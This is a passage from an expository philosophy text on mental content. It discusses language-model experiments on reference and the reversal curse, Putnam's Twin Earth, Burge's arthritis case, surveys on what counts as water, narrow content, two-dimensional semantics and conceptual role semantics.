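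The Millian reply fits WATER and AQUA better than WATER and H2O, because the formula "H2O" is not obviously a name. It contains symbols for hydrogen and oxygen, and a Millian who thinks that contents have parts could well say that these elements are parts of its content but not of the content of "water". The pupil's doubt would then have a different content from her knowledge.

### The Personal Relation Task

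Frege's distinction has a counterpart in tests of language models. Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026), in *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, compared how well models and people give the structure of a phrase and find what it refers to. Their Personal Relation Task gives a list of who is a friend, enemy, parent or child of whom among six invented people, then a worked example, then a question such as "Who is Amber's parent's friend?" The correct answer is a person, Felicia, in the extensional version and the formula friend(parent(amber)) in the intensional version. If Amber's friend and Bryan's enemy are both Christina, the two phrases have the same extensional answer but different formulas.

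Half the questions used English words. The other half replaced names and relations with arbitrary letters, so that the formula became x(k(h)) and the person became q. The phrases had two to five relations. The study tested five models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4.1, o3-mini, Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 and a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Each model answered 1,280 questions. Forty people also took part, but they saw only phrases with two relations. The analysis included the 32 people who answered four easy control questions correctly.

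The models gave the right formula 95.0% of the time and the right person 79.8% of the time. People showed the opposite pattern, with 71.1% for formulas and 82.8% for persons. But the averages for the models include the longer phrases. On phrases with two relations, the models scored 95.8% and 90.3%, a much smaller gap. The averages for these shorter phrases also show where the contrast comes from:

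| | Formula, English | Person, English | Formula, letters | Person, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models | 97.8% | 96.5% | 93.8% | 84.0% |
| 32 people | 89.1% | 84.4% | 53.1% | 81.3% |

With English words, people did slightly better on formulas than on persons, though this may be chance. They were better at finding persons overall because they had trouble writing formulas in letters, so the result is weak evidence that people are naturally better with referents than with senses.

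Evelo and colleagues think the results support the view that language models lack grounding, meaning contact with the things that words are about. The task gives only weak evidence for this, because its "referents" are names or letters in a prompt. Felicia, for example, doesn't exist outside the prompt, and a model finds her by looking up Amber's parent in a list and then that person's friend. The English formulas are even less demanding, because a model can produce them by rearranging the words of the question and adding brackets. So a model could score well without grasping a mode of presentation, or score badly even if its words do refer.

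The two versions of Qwen2.5 suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the models lack practice at working through several steps. With five relations and letters instead of words, the standard version found the right person in 25% of cases and the reasoning version in 77.5%. The reasoning version's extra training gave it that practice but no new contact with people or objects. This is only one pair of models, but Evelo and colleagues also treat the weakness as something that training can fix. The study does establish that these models can give different analyses of two phrases that refer to the same individual.

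### The reversal curse

Identity works in both directions, so we expect someone who has learned that water is H2O to name the liquid when she hears the formula and to give the formula when she hears the word. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models often could not reverse a learned fact in this way. They trained GPT-3 further on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 facts in each order and 30 wordings of each fact.

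When the training sentences put the description first, GPT-3 correctly answered 96.7% of questions in the same order and 0.1% in the reverse order. When they put the name first, the scores were 50.0% and 0.0%. In the reverse order, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. In a less controlled experiment, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name.

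The models easily reversed the fact when it was in the prompt, so their failure was not due to an inability to reason about identity. Berglund and colleagues suggest that it comes from training. Training on a sentence of the form "A is B" makes the network better at predicting B after A, but does not reward it for predicting A after B. People also find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards, but Berglund and colleagues knew of no human case where reverse recall fails so completely.

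"A is B" is only a rough label for these facts, since a mother is not identical to her child. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) stresses that a proper test must use the correct inverse relation, such as "son of" for "mother of", and not just swap the names.

Later work has mostly confirmed that the order in which training text states a fact matters, and has found ways around the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% on a reversal task for GLM, a model trained partly by filling in blanks, against 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversals. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026),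 a controlled study, training on both orders largely removed the failures, and the remaining evidence pointed to a left-to-right bias rather than a failure to understand inverse relations. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a model trained only on the forward order will not favour the correct reverse answer over the wrong ones.

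A model that can recall a fact in both directions may still not have a single representation of it. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained a small model, Gemma-3 4B, on invented facts, each shown with a word or name blanked out and then as a complete sentence. Its score on reversed facts about celebrities rose from near zero to 45.0%, but fell to zero if the training never blanked out the name that the reversed question asked for. The activations for a fact were far from those for its reverse, and a linear probe could not distinguish the step between a fact and its reverse from the step between a fact and an unrelated one. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model probably stores two separate entries, though they allow that a nonlinear relation might connect them.

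The pupil who missed the remark in her chemistry lesson never learned that water is H2O, whereas GPT-3 had the identity in its training data but could retrieve it in only one direction. The later experiments matter more for the dispute about vehicles. We would normally say that someone who can get from water to H2O and back has one belief that connects two concepts. But one system could do this with a single stored connection and another with two, and we could not tell them apart by their answers.

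### Are neural networks purely extensional?

In *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language*, Saba (2023) argued that neural networks are "purely extensional" because they deal only with numerical values. He predicted that language models would always fail where it matters how we think of a thing. To support this, he asked a model whether √256 could replace 16 in "I saw Mary teaching her little brother that 7 + 9 = 16", given that the two are equal. The model answered yes. It also replaced "the capital of Spain" with "Madrid" in a sentence about John's beliefs, producing "John thinks Madrid was not always Madrid".

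These are real mistakes, but two prompts cannot show that every neural network must make them. The argument from numbers also fails, because numbers describe the vehicle, and a network can use different numbers for "16" and "√256" although the expressions have the same value. A neuroscientist can also describe brain activity in numbers, but this doesn't imply that people can't distinguish water from H2O. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, points out that current models represent the same word differently in different contexts, such as "play" in "the children play" and in "theatrical play". So the numerical format doesn't prevent a model from treating "Madrid" differently after "John thinks".

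The experiments also count against Saba. A purely extensional system could not reliably give different formulas for two phrases that pick out the same person, as the models in the Personal Relation Task did. The reversal curse is even harder to reconcile with his view. "Uriah Hawthorne" and "the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" stand for the same invented man, so a purely extensional system would treat them alike. GPT-3 depended so heavily on the expression that it could not get from one to the other.

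None of this shows that models handle reports of belief correctly, which was the subject of Saba's prompts. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) describes a more suitable test, with tens of thousands of sentence pairs in which two expressions for the same thing appear after verbs like "believe". It used GPT-2 and BERT, which are old enough that its results are weak evidence about current models. A new version would also need unfamiliar examples, because a model could have learned from its training text that Lois Lane doesn't know Clark Kent is Superman.

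## Twin Earth: the same psychology with a different extension

In Frege's cases, one person has two concepts of a single thing. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam described an opposite case, in which two people have the same psychology but their words apply to different things. If he was right, what is inside a thinker's head is not enough to determine what her concepts apply to.

### Oscar and his duplicate

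Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagined a distant planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like ours. Some of its inhabitants speak English. But the liquid in its lakes and seas is XYZ, Putnam's abbreviation for a compound with a very long formula, rather than H2O. At normal temperatures and pressures XYZ looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the inhabitants call it "water". Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that the word meant the same there as at home. After testing the liquid, they would report that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ.

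Putnam then moved the story back to 1750, when no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar is an ordinary English speaker on Earth. Twin Oscar, his counterpart, has the same appearance, feelings and interior monologue. Whatever Oscar believes about the liquid he calls "water", Twin Oscar believes about the liquid he calls "water". The argument from their case is short:

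1. Oscar and Twin Oscar are in the same psychological state.
2. The extension of Oscar's word "water" includes H2O but not XYZ, and the extension of Twin Oscar's includes XYZ but not H2O.
3. If a speaker's psychological state fixed the extension of his words, two speakers in the same state would use "water" with the same extension.
4. Therefore, a speaker's psychological state does not fix the extension of his words.

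The third premise only spells out what "fixed" means. In the first, Putnam used "psychological state" only for states that require nothing to exist apart from the thinker. This excludes a man's jealousy of his neighbour, which requires the neighbour to exist. Anyone who objected that Oscar is thinking about H2O, and that Twin Oscar has never been in that state, would be conceding the main point, because the difference between their states would then depend on the liquid in the lakes around them.

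The second premise needs the most support. Putnam defended it with an account of how "water" gets its extension. Someone points to a glass and says "this liquid is called water". Anything else is water if it is the same liquid as most of the stuff that he and other speakers have called "water". If the glass turns out to contain gin, he will withdraw the definition. Finding out whether two liquids are the same may take a lot of science. An English speaker in 1750 could therefore have mistakenly called a bottle of XYZ "water", and a chemist a century later could have corrected him without changing the meaning of the word.

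The birth of a foal also changes the extension of HORSE without changing anyone's psychology, but it does so by changing the world, and the concept's intension stays the same. Oscar and Twin Oscar live in a single world, in which one planet has H2O and the other XYZ. If their words had the same intension, they would have the same extension in that world. Their extensions differ, so their intensions must differ too, at least if an intension takes only the world as input.

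We needed a fine-grained notion of content to explain the pupil's doubt about H2O. The twins, however, think of different substances in what seems to be the same way, and a notion of content that depends only on how things seem to them cannot determine which substance each is thinking about. So it is doubtful that a single notion of content can both explain a thinker's reasoning and determine what her thoughts are about.

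### From words to thoughts

Putnam summed up his result as "'meanings' just ain't in the head". One could accept this about word meanings and still think that Oscar and Twin Oscar have the same beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* (2002), Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge extended the argument to beliefs in the late 1970s.

Suppose a traveller shows a jug of H2O to Oscar and later to Twin Oscar, and each has a thought he would express as "there is water in that jug". Oscar's thought is true, but Twin Oscar's is false because the jug contains no XYZ. The jug and its contents were the same both times, so the two thoughts must differ in what would make them true. Even before the traveller's visit, Oscar believes that water is wet, while Twin Oscar has no beliefs about water because he has never seen it or heard of it.

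On Burge's view, the twins' thoughts are in their heads, but what makes them the thoughts they are lies partly outside. Similarly, a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery can be in the same wallet and differ only in where they were printed. A review of Burge's essay collection *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls Putnam's slogan misleading because it suggests that the thoughts themselves are outside the head.

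Burge's best-known example, from *Individualism and the mental* (Burge 1979), has three steps and requires no second planet or hidden chemistry. In the first step, a man has many ordinary beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He comes to think it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised but gives up the belief, and asks what else could be wrong with his thigh.

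In the second step, Burge imagined that the man had grown up with the same bodily history, including the same pains and the same sounds reaching his ears, but in a community that used "arthritis" differently. Doctors and dictionaries there apply the word to various rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. In the third step, Burge judged that the man in this imagined situation has no beliefs about arthritis, since no word he knows means arthritis. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a different belief, which may well be true. The two situations differ only in how the people around him use the word.

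Externalism is the view that some content depends on a thinker's surroundings. In Putnam's case it depends on the natural environment, and in Burge's on the social one. Burge gave similar examples about sofas and contracts, so if his argument works, externalism holds for far more than concepts of substances with a hidden structure.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* describes an objection that Kent Bach, Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal have made in different forms. On this objection, someone who thinks arthritis can occur in the thigh lacks the concept ARTHRITIS and has another concept, THARTHRITIS, which also covers ailments of the thigh. He would have that concept in either community, and his belief would be true in both.

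The man's reaction to his doctor counts against this. If he had been thinking of tharthritis, the doctor would have shown only that he had used the wrong word, and he could have answered that he still had the disease he was worried about. Instead he dropped the belief, which suggests he had always meant the disease doctors call "arthritis". This defence depends on his willingness to defer to the doctor, and some people would dispute the correction. Burge also never settled how much someone must understand to have a concept. A man who thought arthritis was a kind of bird would presumably not have the concept, however readily he accepted correction.

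### Duplicates with water in them

More than half of a human body is water. If Twin Earth has none, Twin Oscar's cells must contain something else, so he cannot be an exact duplicate of Oscar.

The usual reply is to change the example. Putnam also imagined that the words "aluminum" and "molybdenum" are switched on Twin Earth, where people make their pots and pans of molybdenum. In another example, he said that he could not tell an elm from a beech, although his word "elm" applied only to elms. The elm example may be the better reply, because human bodies contain traces of aluminum.

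However, in these examples some people on each planet can tell the two metals or the two trees apart. Putnam's word "elm" applied to elms because he relied on such people. One could therefore accept the elm case but still hold that the knowledge of a whole community fixes the extensions of its words, a view the water case is supposed to refute. Diamond would avoid both problems, because it is not part of the body and in 1750 nobody had yet shown that it is a form of carbon. Twin Earth could have stones of another composition that no jeweller of the time could have distinguished from diamonds.

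Also, the first premise requires only that the twins be psychologically alike, not that they be exact duplicates. Two people can presumably have the same feelings and make the same inferences even if their cells contain different liquids.

### Is water simply H2O?

The second premise assumes that science can determine what counts as the same liquid. Chemists would qualify the claim that water is H2O. As Soames notes in *Is H20 a Liquid* (2023), people often count deuterium oxide, D2O, as a kind of water and call it "heavy water". Deuterium is a form of hydrogen whose atoms have an extra neutron, and even pure water frequently contains small amounts of it. At any moment, about two in every billion molecules in a glass of water have also split into ions, and without these ions pure water would hardly conduct electricity. A more careful statement might be that water is what results from putting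 many H2O molecules together.

The philosopher Joseph LaPorte drew a stronger conclusion from heavy water. *Dwatery ocean* (Massimi, 2012) describes and criticizes his view. LaPorte imagined a Deuterium Earth with an ocean of D2O. He concluded that H2O content is neither necessary nor sufficient for something to count as water, and that chemists did not discover that water is H2O. On his view, earlier usage had left open whether the word "water" applied to D2O.

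Even if LaPorte is right, the second premise may still be true. It may be unclear whether D2O was in the extension of "water" in 1750, but it does not follow that the answer is also unclear for a compound with a long and quite different formula. Similarly, it can be unclear whether dusk counts as night even though noon clearly does not.

The harder question is why composition should matter more than other similarities. Oscar's glass of water resembles a glass of XYZ in look, taste and use, and nobody in 1750 had grounds to say that these similarities didn't count. Soon after Putnam's article appeared, Eddy Zemach objected that pointing to a local sample would not have singled out H2O. The preprint *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that substances with fixed essences do not fit the way scientists classify things, and that an externalist who gives up essences cannot support Putnam's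 verdict about Twin Earth. The real word "jade" does not follow composition. It covers two chemically different minerals, and people kept using it for both after they learned this.

Externalists can answer that speakers intended "water" to name a kind whose instances share an underlying nature, whatever it is, and that the water on Earth turned out to have one. If half the lakes on Earth had contained XYZ, the word would have covered both liquids, as "jade" covers two minerals. This answer depends on a claim about what ordinary speakers intend, and psychologists can test how they use the word.

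### What people count as water

Malt (1994), in *WATER IS NOT H2O*, asked people to judge how much H2O various liquids contain. The study had four experiments with 159 undergraduates. If people apply "water" by composition, the liquids they call "water" should be the ones they think contain H2O, or contain a high proportion of it. The judgements fit neither pattern well. On average, the students judged that tea is 91% H2O and salt water only 83%. Their other judgements suggested that a liquid's use, location and source also affect whether people call it "water".

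These results support the earlier point about tea and muddy river water. But the Twin Earth argument depends on a different claim, that a liquid with no H2O is not water. Tea and salt water can't test this claim because both contain plenty of H2O.

Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O* (2020), tested the claim directly. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each person read one story, about a liquid, a metal or an animal from Twin Earth. It lacked the underlying nature of water, gold or tigers, and either resembled them in every observable way or did not resemble them at all. The participants then chose the statement they agreed with most. The third option was that there is a sense in which the liquid is water, but that, given what it really means to be water, there is also a sense in which it is "not truly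 water at all". The results for the liquid were:

| | Is water | Is not water | Is water in one sense but not in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks and tastes like water | 21% | 25% | 54% |
| Does not resemble water | 4% | 81% | 15% |

Only a quarter gave the answer that philosophers have usually taken for granted. The figure was 26% for gold and 37% for tigers. In a second experiment, 182 people rated the two halves of the third option separately, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). When the thing had the familiar appearance, the average rating was 4.73 for the statement that in a sense it belongs to the kind, and 4.39 for the statement that in a sense it does not. Later experiments found that context affects such judgements, and that graduate students at elite universities also use two criteria.

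Tobia and colleagues conclude that people have two criteria for water, one for its observable properties and one for its deeper nature. But the first experiment did not offer the option "sort of water", so people who thought of XYZ as a borderline case would probably have chosen the two-sense statement. The ratings in the second experiment are close to the midpoint of 4, which also fits the interpretation that people see XYZ as a borderline case. And 15% chose the two-sense statement even for a liquid that had neither the nature nor the look of water, so some people may prefer a statement that hedges.

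In *Reports from Twin Earth* (2021), Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä describe three further experiments whose results fit the borderline interpretation better. Ordinary speakers treated both appearance and underlying nature as central. Their judgements varied by degree, depending on how similar a new sample was to familiar, standard ones. Haukioja and colleagues think these results are a problem for internalist as well as externalist theories.

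On either interpretation, the second premise is too simple. If "water" has two senses, the twins' words have the same extension in the everyday sense, because both H2O and XYZ fall under it. But 79% of the participants who read about the water-like liquid agreed that in at least one sense it is not water, and the argument works for that sense. If membership is a matter of degree, H2O falls fully under Oscar's word and XYZ only partly, while the reverse holds for Twin Oscar, whose standard samples are XYZ. The extensions still differ, although the twins' psychology is the same. Some philosophers would deny that a theory of reference has to agree with surveys, but Putnam's own argument relied heavily on what we would say about the visiting spaceship.

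### Dry Earth

In the late 1990s the philosopher Paul Boghossian added a third planet, Dry Earth, where everyone has the illusion of seeing and drinking a clear liquid that flows in the rivers. No such liquid exists there. Dry Oscar has the same experiences as Oscar, uses the word "water" in the same sentences and draws the same conclusions from them. An externalist has to say what concept Dry Oscar expresses with the word, even though there is no substance on the planet to help determine it.

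One answer is that he has no concept and only seems to be thinking. This is hard to believe, because his thought that there is water in the river seems to explain why he goes there, in the ordinary way. Segal makes a similar point about ghosts and phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. People had concepts of both, reasoned with them and acted on them, and it made no difference to their reasoning that the concepts applied to nothing.

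The answer also has the odd consequence that Oscar could work out by reasoning alone that water exists. He knows by reflection that he has the concept WATER, and people can have that concept only where there is water. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Sawyer and Bill Brewer have accepted something like this. Burge avoids it by allowing that people may be able to think about a substance that has never existed around them, for instance because others have theorized about it. But theorizing can't explain how Dry Oscar could think about water, because he lives in 1750 among people with no theory of H2O or XYZ.

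Another answer is that Dry Oscar has a descriptive concept, such as CLEAR DRINKABLE LIQUID IN THE RIVERS. Putnam allowed for "fallback" conditions when a sample turns out not to be what the speaker supposed. But a descriptive concept has parts, and Oscar's WATER apparently has none. It would be strange for their concepts to differ in this way when nothing in their heads differs.

Besson, in *Empty Natural Kind Terms and Dry-Earth*, argues that externalists have no way to give such empty terms a meaning, but also doubts that Twin Earth stories are a fruitful way to study them. Dry Earth makes it hard to maintain that the twins' thoughts share no content, since Dry Oscar seems to think something, and it is tempting to say that all three think the same thing. It does not show that Oscar's and Twin Oscar's words have the same extension.

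### Narrow and wide content

Philosophers call the content that all three would share "narrow content". A content is narrow if any exact duplicate of the thinker must share it, whatever the duplicate's surroundings or history, and wide otherwise. If Putnam and Burge are right, the content of Oscar's belief that water is wet is wide, because Twin Oscar has no such belief. Two identical language models, one trained on each planet, would be duplicates in the same sense. Burge thinks all or nearly all content is wide, while Segal thinks ordinary content is already narrow. Many others hold that a belief can have both kinds of content, and on two-factor theories its functional role supplies the narrow content.

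Fodor gave an influential argument for narrow content in 1987. We explain what people do by the contents of their beliefs and desires. When Oscar is thirsty he goes to the lake, and so does Twin Oscar, apparently for the same reason. To compare the twins' behaviour we have to put them in the same place, as we would to compare two people's strength. An astronaut who can easily lift a hundred-kilogram weight on the Moon is not necessarily stronger than someone who fails to lift it on Earth. In the same place, the twins do the same things, so the content that explains their behaviour should be one that they share.

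Burge replied that scientists often classify causes by their normal surroundings. For example, a heart and an organ that pumps waste are different organs, even if a surgeon could replace one with the other. The example shows that a science may use wide contents, but not that it would lose anything by also using narrow ones. By 1994, Fodor himself had given up the idea that psychology needs narrow content.

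Another reason to want narrow content is that we seem to know what we are thinking without investigating our surroundings. Suppose someone moves Oscar to Twin Earth in his sleep. At first his thoughts are still about H2O, and he mistakes the local liquid for it. After many years they are presumably about XYZ. He never notices the change, so if he can tell by reflection whether two of his thoughts have the same content, that content isn't wide. Burge answers that Oscar always knows what he is thinking, since "I am thinking that water is wet" takes its content from the thought it describes. But Oscar can't tell by reflection whether his present thought has the same content as one from before the move.

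### The two-dimensional matrix

Chalmers's two-dimensionalism, which distinguishes primary from secondary intensions, describes more exactly what the twins share. It is easiest to explain with a table that treats Earth and Twin Earth as two possible worlds instead of two planets in one galaxy. H2O fills the lakes everywhere in the first world, and XYZ fills them everywhere in the second.

Each row takes one of the two worlds as the actual one, and so fixes what "water" stands for. Each column is a world in which we then evaluate the sentence. The left half of the table is for "Water is H2O" and the right half for "Water fills the lakes":

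| World taken as actual | "Water is H2O", at Earth | "Water is H2O", at Twin Earth | "Water fills the lakes", at Earth | "Water fills the lakes", at Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | true | true | true | false |
| Twin Earth | false | false | false | true |

If Earth is actual, "water" stands for H2O. "Water is H2O" then means that H2O is H2O, which is true in both worlds, even though the lakes of Twin Earth contain XYZ. If Twin Earth is actual, "water" stands for XYZ, and the same sentence means that XYZ is H2O, which is false in both worlds. So each row has the same value throughout. This is Kripke's result that "water is H2O" is necessary if true.

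The diagonal gives the sentence's truth value at each world when we also take that world as actual. For "Water is H2O", the diagonal value is true at Earth and false at Twin Earth, so someone who does not know which of the two worlds she lives in does not know whether the sentence is true, even though it expresses a necessary proposition on Earth and an impossible one on Twin Earth. For "Water fills the lakes", each row has one true and one false value, but both diagonal values are true, so Oscar could be confident of that sentence without knowing any chemistry.

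Each row of the table gives a wide content. Oscar's is in the first row and Twin Oscar's is in the second, because they live in different worlds. But the twins share the whole table, including its diagonal, so that is a natural place to look for their narrow content.

### Fodor's and Chalmers's versions of narrow content

In 1987 Fodor proposed, much as Stephen White had earlier, that a narrow content is a function from contexts to wide contents. The function for WATER returns H2O for Earth and XYZ for Twin Earth. In the table, it takes the name of a row and returns the row. The context must include where the thinker acquired the concept, because Oscar still thinks about H2O when he first arrives on Twin Earth.

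Fodor admitted that on this account nobody can say what a narrow content is, because any English sentence used to express it already has a wide content. Valerie Walker and Stephen Stich suggested a bracket notation, in which people believe that [water is wet] if they believe that water is wet or if their brain state duplicates that of someone who does. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this gives the same narrow content to every belief with the same wide content. On a Millian view, the pupil's belief that water is wet and a chemist's belief that H2O is wet would then have the same narrow content, so narrow content could not explain why the pupil accepts that water is wet but not that H2O is wet.

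A more basic objection is that such a function doesn't represent anything without a context. The rule for "I" is that it stands for whoever is speaking, but the rule is not about anyone in particular. Similarly, Fodor's function for "water is wet" is neither true nor false. We get something true or false only when we add that the thinker grew up on Earth or on Twin Earth, and then we have a wide content. If nothing represents unless it can misrepresent, Fodor's narrow content is not a representation and should perhaps not count as content. One can answer that it still explains something, since it specifies what the twins and their surroundings each contribute to the contents of the twins' thoughts, but this doesn't give the twins a belief in common.

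Chalmers identifies narrow content with the primary intension, which corresponds to the diagonal. The objection has less force against this view because a primary intension gives a truth value for each world taken as actual, and so has its own truth conditions. Roughly, Oscar's belief that water is wet is true if the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes around him is wet. Twin Oscar's belief has the same condition, and both beliefs are true. Dry Oscar's belief that there is water in the river also has a truth condition, but the belief is false. Chalmers uses worlds with a marked thinker and time, so that "around him" picks out different lakes for each twin even if both live in the same galaxy.

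However, the condition may not itself be narrow. The words "liquid" and "lake" may have wide contents for the same reasons as "water". We could replace them with descriptions, but those would need words too, and nobody has shown that we would ever reach a vocabulary with only narrow contents. For Chalmers, a primary intension reflects the verdicts that a thinker would reach on ideal reflection, given a full account of how a world might turn out, so the thinker doesn't need to have a definition in mind. But someone has to state that account in words that Oscar and Twin Oscar understand in the same way, so the same difficulty arises.

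The arthritis example requires a different kind of condition, perhaps that the man has whatever disease the experts around him call "arthritis". His belief would then have the same narrow content in both communities. But it would also be partly about experts and their use of a word, when he seemed to be thinking only about his leg.

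## Functional role as what makes a concept the concept it is

Conceptual role semantics is the view that a mental representation is the concept AND, or the concept WATER, because of the part it plays in a thinker's perception, inference and action. Similarly, a button that replaces a lost chess bishop is a bishop because the players move it along diagonals, whatever its shape. Two-factor theories are one version of this view, and they hold that this role supplies the narrow content of a thought. Oscar, Twin Oscar and Dry Oscar share narrow content because they all connect the word "water" with thirst, rain and rivers in the same way, even though Oscar and Twin Oscar live among different liquids and Dry Oscar lives among none.

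Functional role also helps explain why a state is a belief and not some other attitude. As Margolis and Laurence describe the usual account, a representation is a belief if it figures in mental processes in the way characteristic of beliefs. The belief that it will rain and the hope that it will rain both contain the concept RAIN, but only the belief makes people take an umbrella. According to conceptual role semantics, the role of RAIN also makes it the concept it is, but someone could accept the account of belief and still deny this.

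Philosophers disagree even about how popular the view is. Fodor and the American philosopher Ernest Lepore, its best-known critics, describe it in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* as practically gospel throughout the cognitive sciences, while Block (1993) calls it "an embattled minority position" in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*.

### The role of AND

The theory is easiest to apply to logical concepts. Suppose a thinker has a mental symbol, •, that joins two thoughts into one, and that she reasons with it in three ways:

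1. If she believes *P* and believes *Q*, she tends to believe *P* • *Q*.
2. If she believes *P* • *Q*, she tends to believe *P*.
3. If she believes *P* • *Q*, she tends to believe *Q*.

Logicians call a rule like (1) an introduction rule, because it brings the symbol in, and rules like (2) and (3) elimination rules, because they take it out. Given these rules, • seems to mean "and". It could not mean "or", because a person who believes that today is Monday or Tuesday does not go on to conclude that it is Monday.

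The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the rules for "and" may explain its truth table, although logicians usually start with the table and accept the rules because they fit it. If the three transitions never lead from truths to a falsehood, the role gives us the truth table for "and". By (1), *P* • *Q* is true whenever *P* and *Q* are both true. By (2) and (3), it is true only then.

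Not every set of rules yields a concept. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior invented the connective "tonk", which has the introduction rule of "or" and the elimination rule of "and". From "snow is white" one may infer "snow is white tonk grass is red", and from that "grass is red". With "tonk", one could infer anything from anything. Role theorists therefore need to restrict which roles can yield a concept. One proposal is that the rules for a new symbol must not allow new conclusions that can be stated without it.

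### Defining several concepts together

The concept VIXEN has fairly simple rules too. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, a person with the concept is ready to infer that a female fox is a vixen and that a vixen is a mammal. But these rules use the concepts FOX and MAMMAL, which need rules of their own, and eventually these will lead back to concepts we started with.

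Physics offers examples of such circles. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, recalls meeting "energy", "momentum", "acceleration" and "mass" all at once in his first physics course. He learned how the new terms related to one another, a little about how they related to old ones, and how to get the right numbers when he solved problems, but he never learned definitions of them in words he already knew.

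A method that Lewis developed from an idea of the British philosopher Frank Ramsey makes such circles harmless by defining all the concepts at once. Take a very small theory of how someone uses WATER, ICE and STEAM:

- The sight of a clear liquid running from a tap tends to cause the belief that there is WATER.
- The belief that ICE is getting warm tends to cause the belief that there will be WATER.
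- The belief that WATER is boiling tends to cause the belief that there will be STEAM.
- The belief that there is WATER, together with thirst, tends to cause drinking.

Now replace WATER, ICE and STEAM throughout with the variables *x*, *y* and *z*, and call the result *T*(*x*, *y*, *z*). This describes a pattern that three representations might fit, without naming any of the three concepts. The definitions are then:

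- A representation *r* is a WATER concept if and only if ∃*y*∃*z* *T*(*r*, *y*, *z*).
- A representation *r* is an ICE concept if and only if ∃*x*∃*z* *T*(*x*, *r*, *z*).

In words, *r* is a WATER concept if there are two other representations that, together with *r*, fit the pattern in the right order. STEAM is defined the same way. None of these definitions is circular, because WATER, ICE and STEAM don't occur on the right-hand side. In a complete theory, every other concept, including WARM and BOILING, would also become a variable. Only inputs such as the sight of the liquid, outputs such as drinking, and the causal relations between them would remain fixed. The theory also couldn't use phrases like "the belief that", since it is supposed to explain what beliefs are about. Block admits that describing roles without relying on meanings is a daunting project, but thinks that causal theories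 of reference face a similar one.

The pattern also has to be rich enough to tell the concepts apart. Suppose we try to define CAT and DOG from three facts: kittens grow into cats, puppies grow into dogs, and nothing is both a cat and a dog. If we swap CAT with DOG and KITTEN with PUPPY, all three remain true, so the pattern doesn't settle which representation is CAT. Block uses these concepts to show that traditional definitions don't provide enough inferences. We could add that dogs bark, or what dogs look like, but neither is part of what "dog" means in the traditional sense. (Permutation arguments raise a similar difficulty for much richer patterns.)

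### Short-arm and long-arm roles

The first line of the small theory mentions the sight of a clear liquid. This could mean a certain pattern of stimulation in the eyes, whatever caused it, or seeing the liquid itself. Philosophers call a role short-arm if it begins with stimulation and ends with bodily movements, and long-arm if it also includes the things that the thinker perceives and acts on. Oscar and Twin Oscar have the same short-arm role for "water" but different long-arm roles, because H2O produces the stimulation in Oscar's case and XYZ in Twin Oscar's.

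Block's conceptual roles are short-arm, meaning that they leave out causes and effects outside the body. They also leave out many inside it, because they include only those that matter for inference, decisions and the like. A happy thought might strengthen someone's immune system, but this effect would not be part of the thought's conceptual role. Block compares this with the culinary role of herring, which includes only what affects human dining or is affected by it. If herring sometimes amuse penguins, that is not part of their culinary role.

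Gilbert Harman, who did much to revive the theory, uses long-arm roles. He holds that something is the concept RED partly because of how it is involved in perceiving red objects, and the concept DANGER partly because of how it affects action. In a 1987 passage in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, Harman goes further and argues that a role must include relations to things in the world, even things in the past and future.

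### What functional roles explain

Functional roles give a natural account of the pupil's doubt about H2O, but the example of Bob and his two Chomskys suggested that we sometimes have to count vehicles too.

This theory also makes empty concepts easier to understand. DRAGON and UNICORN both apply to nothing, but people draw different conclusions from them. Chemists who believed in phlogiston used the word "principle" in a way that no term in modern science matches. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, follows the historian Thomas Kuhn in saying that scientists today cannot understand the phlogiston theory without learning parts of the old language. We would expect this if the meaning of "principle" depends on its role, since a reader would have to learn roughly how the chemists reasoned with the word. Dry Oscar is no special difficulty for short-arm roles either, because he reasons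 with his concept just as Oscar does. Long-arm roles are less helpful in his case, because there is no liquid for his concept's role to reach.

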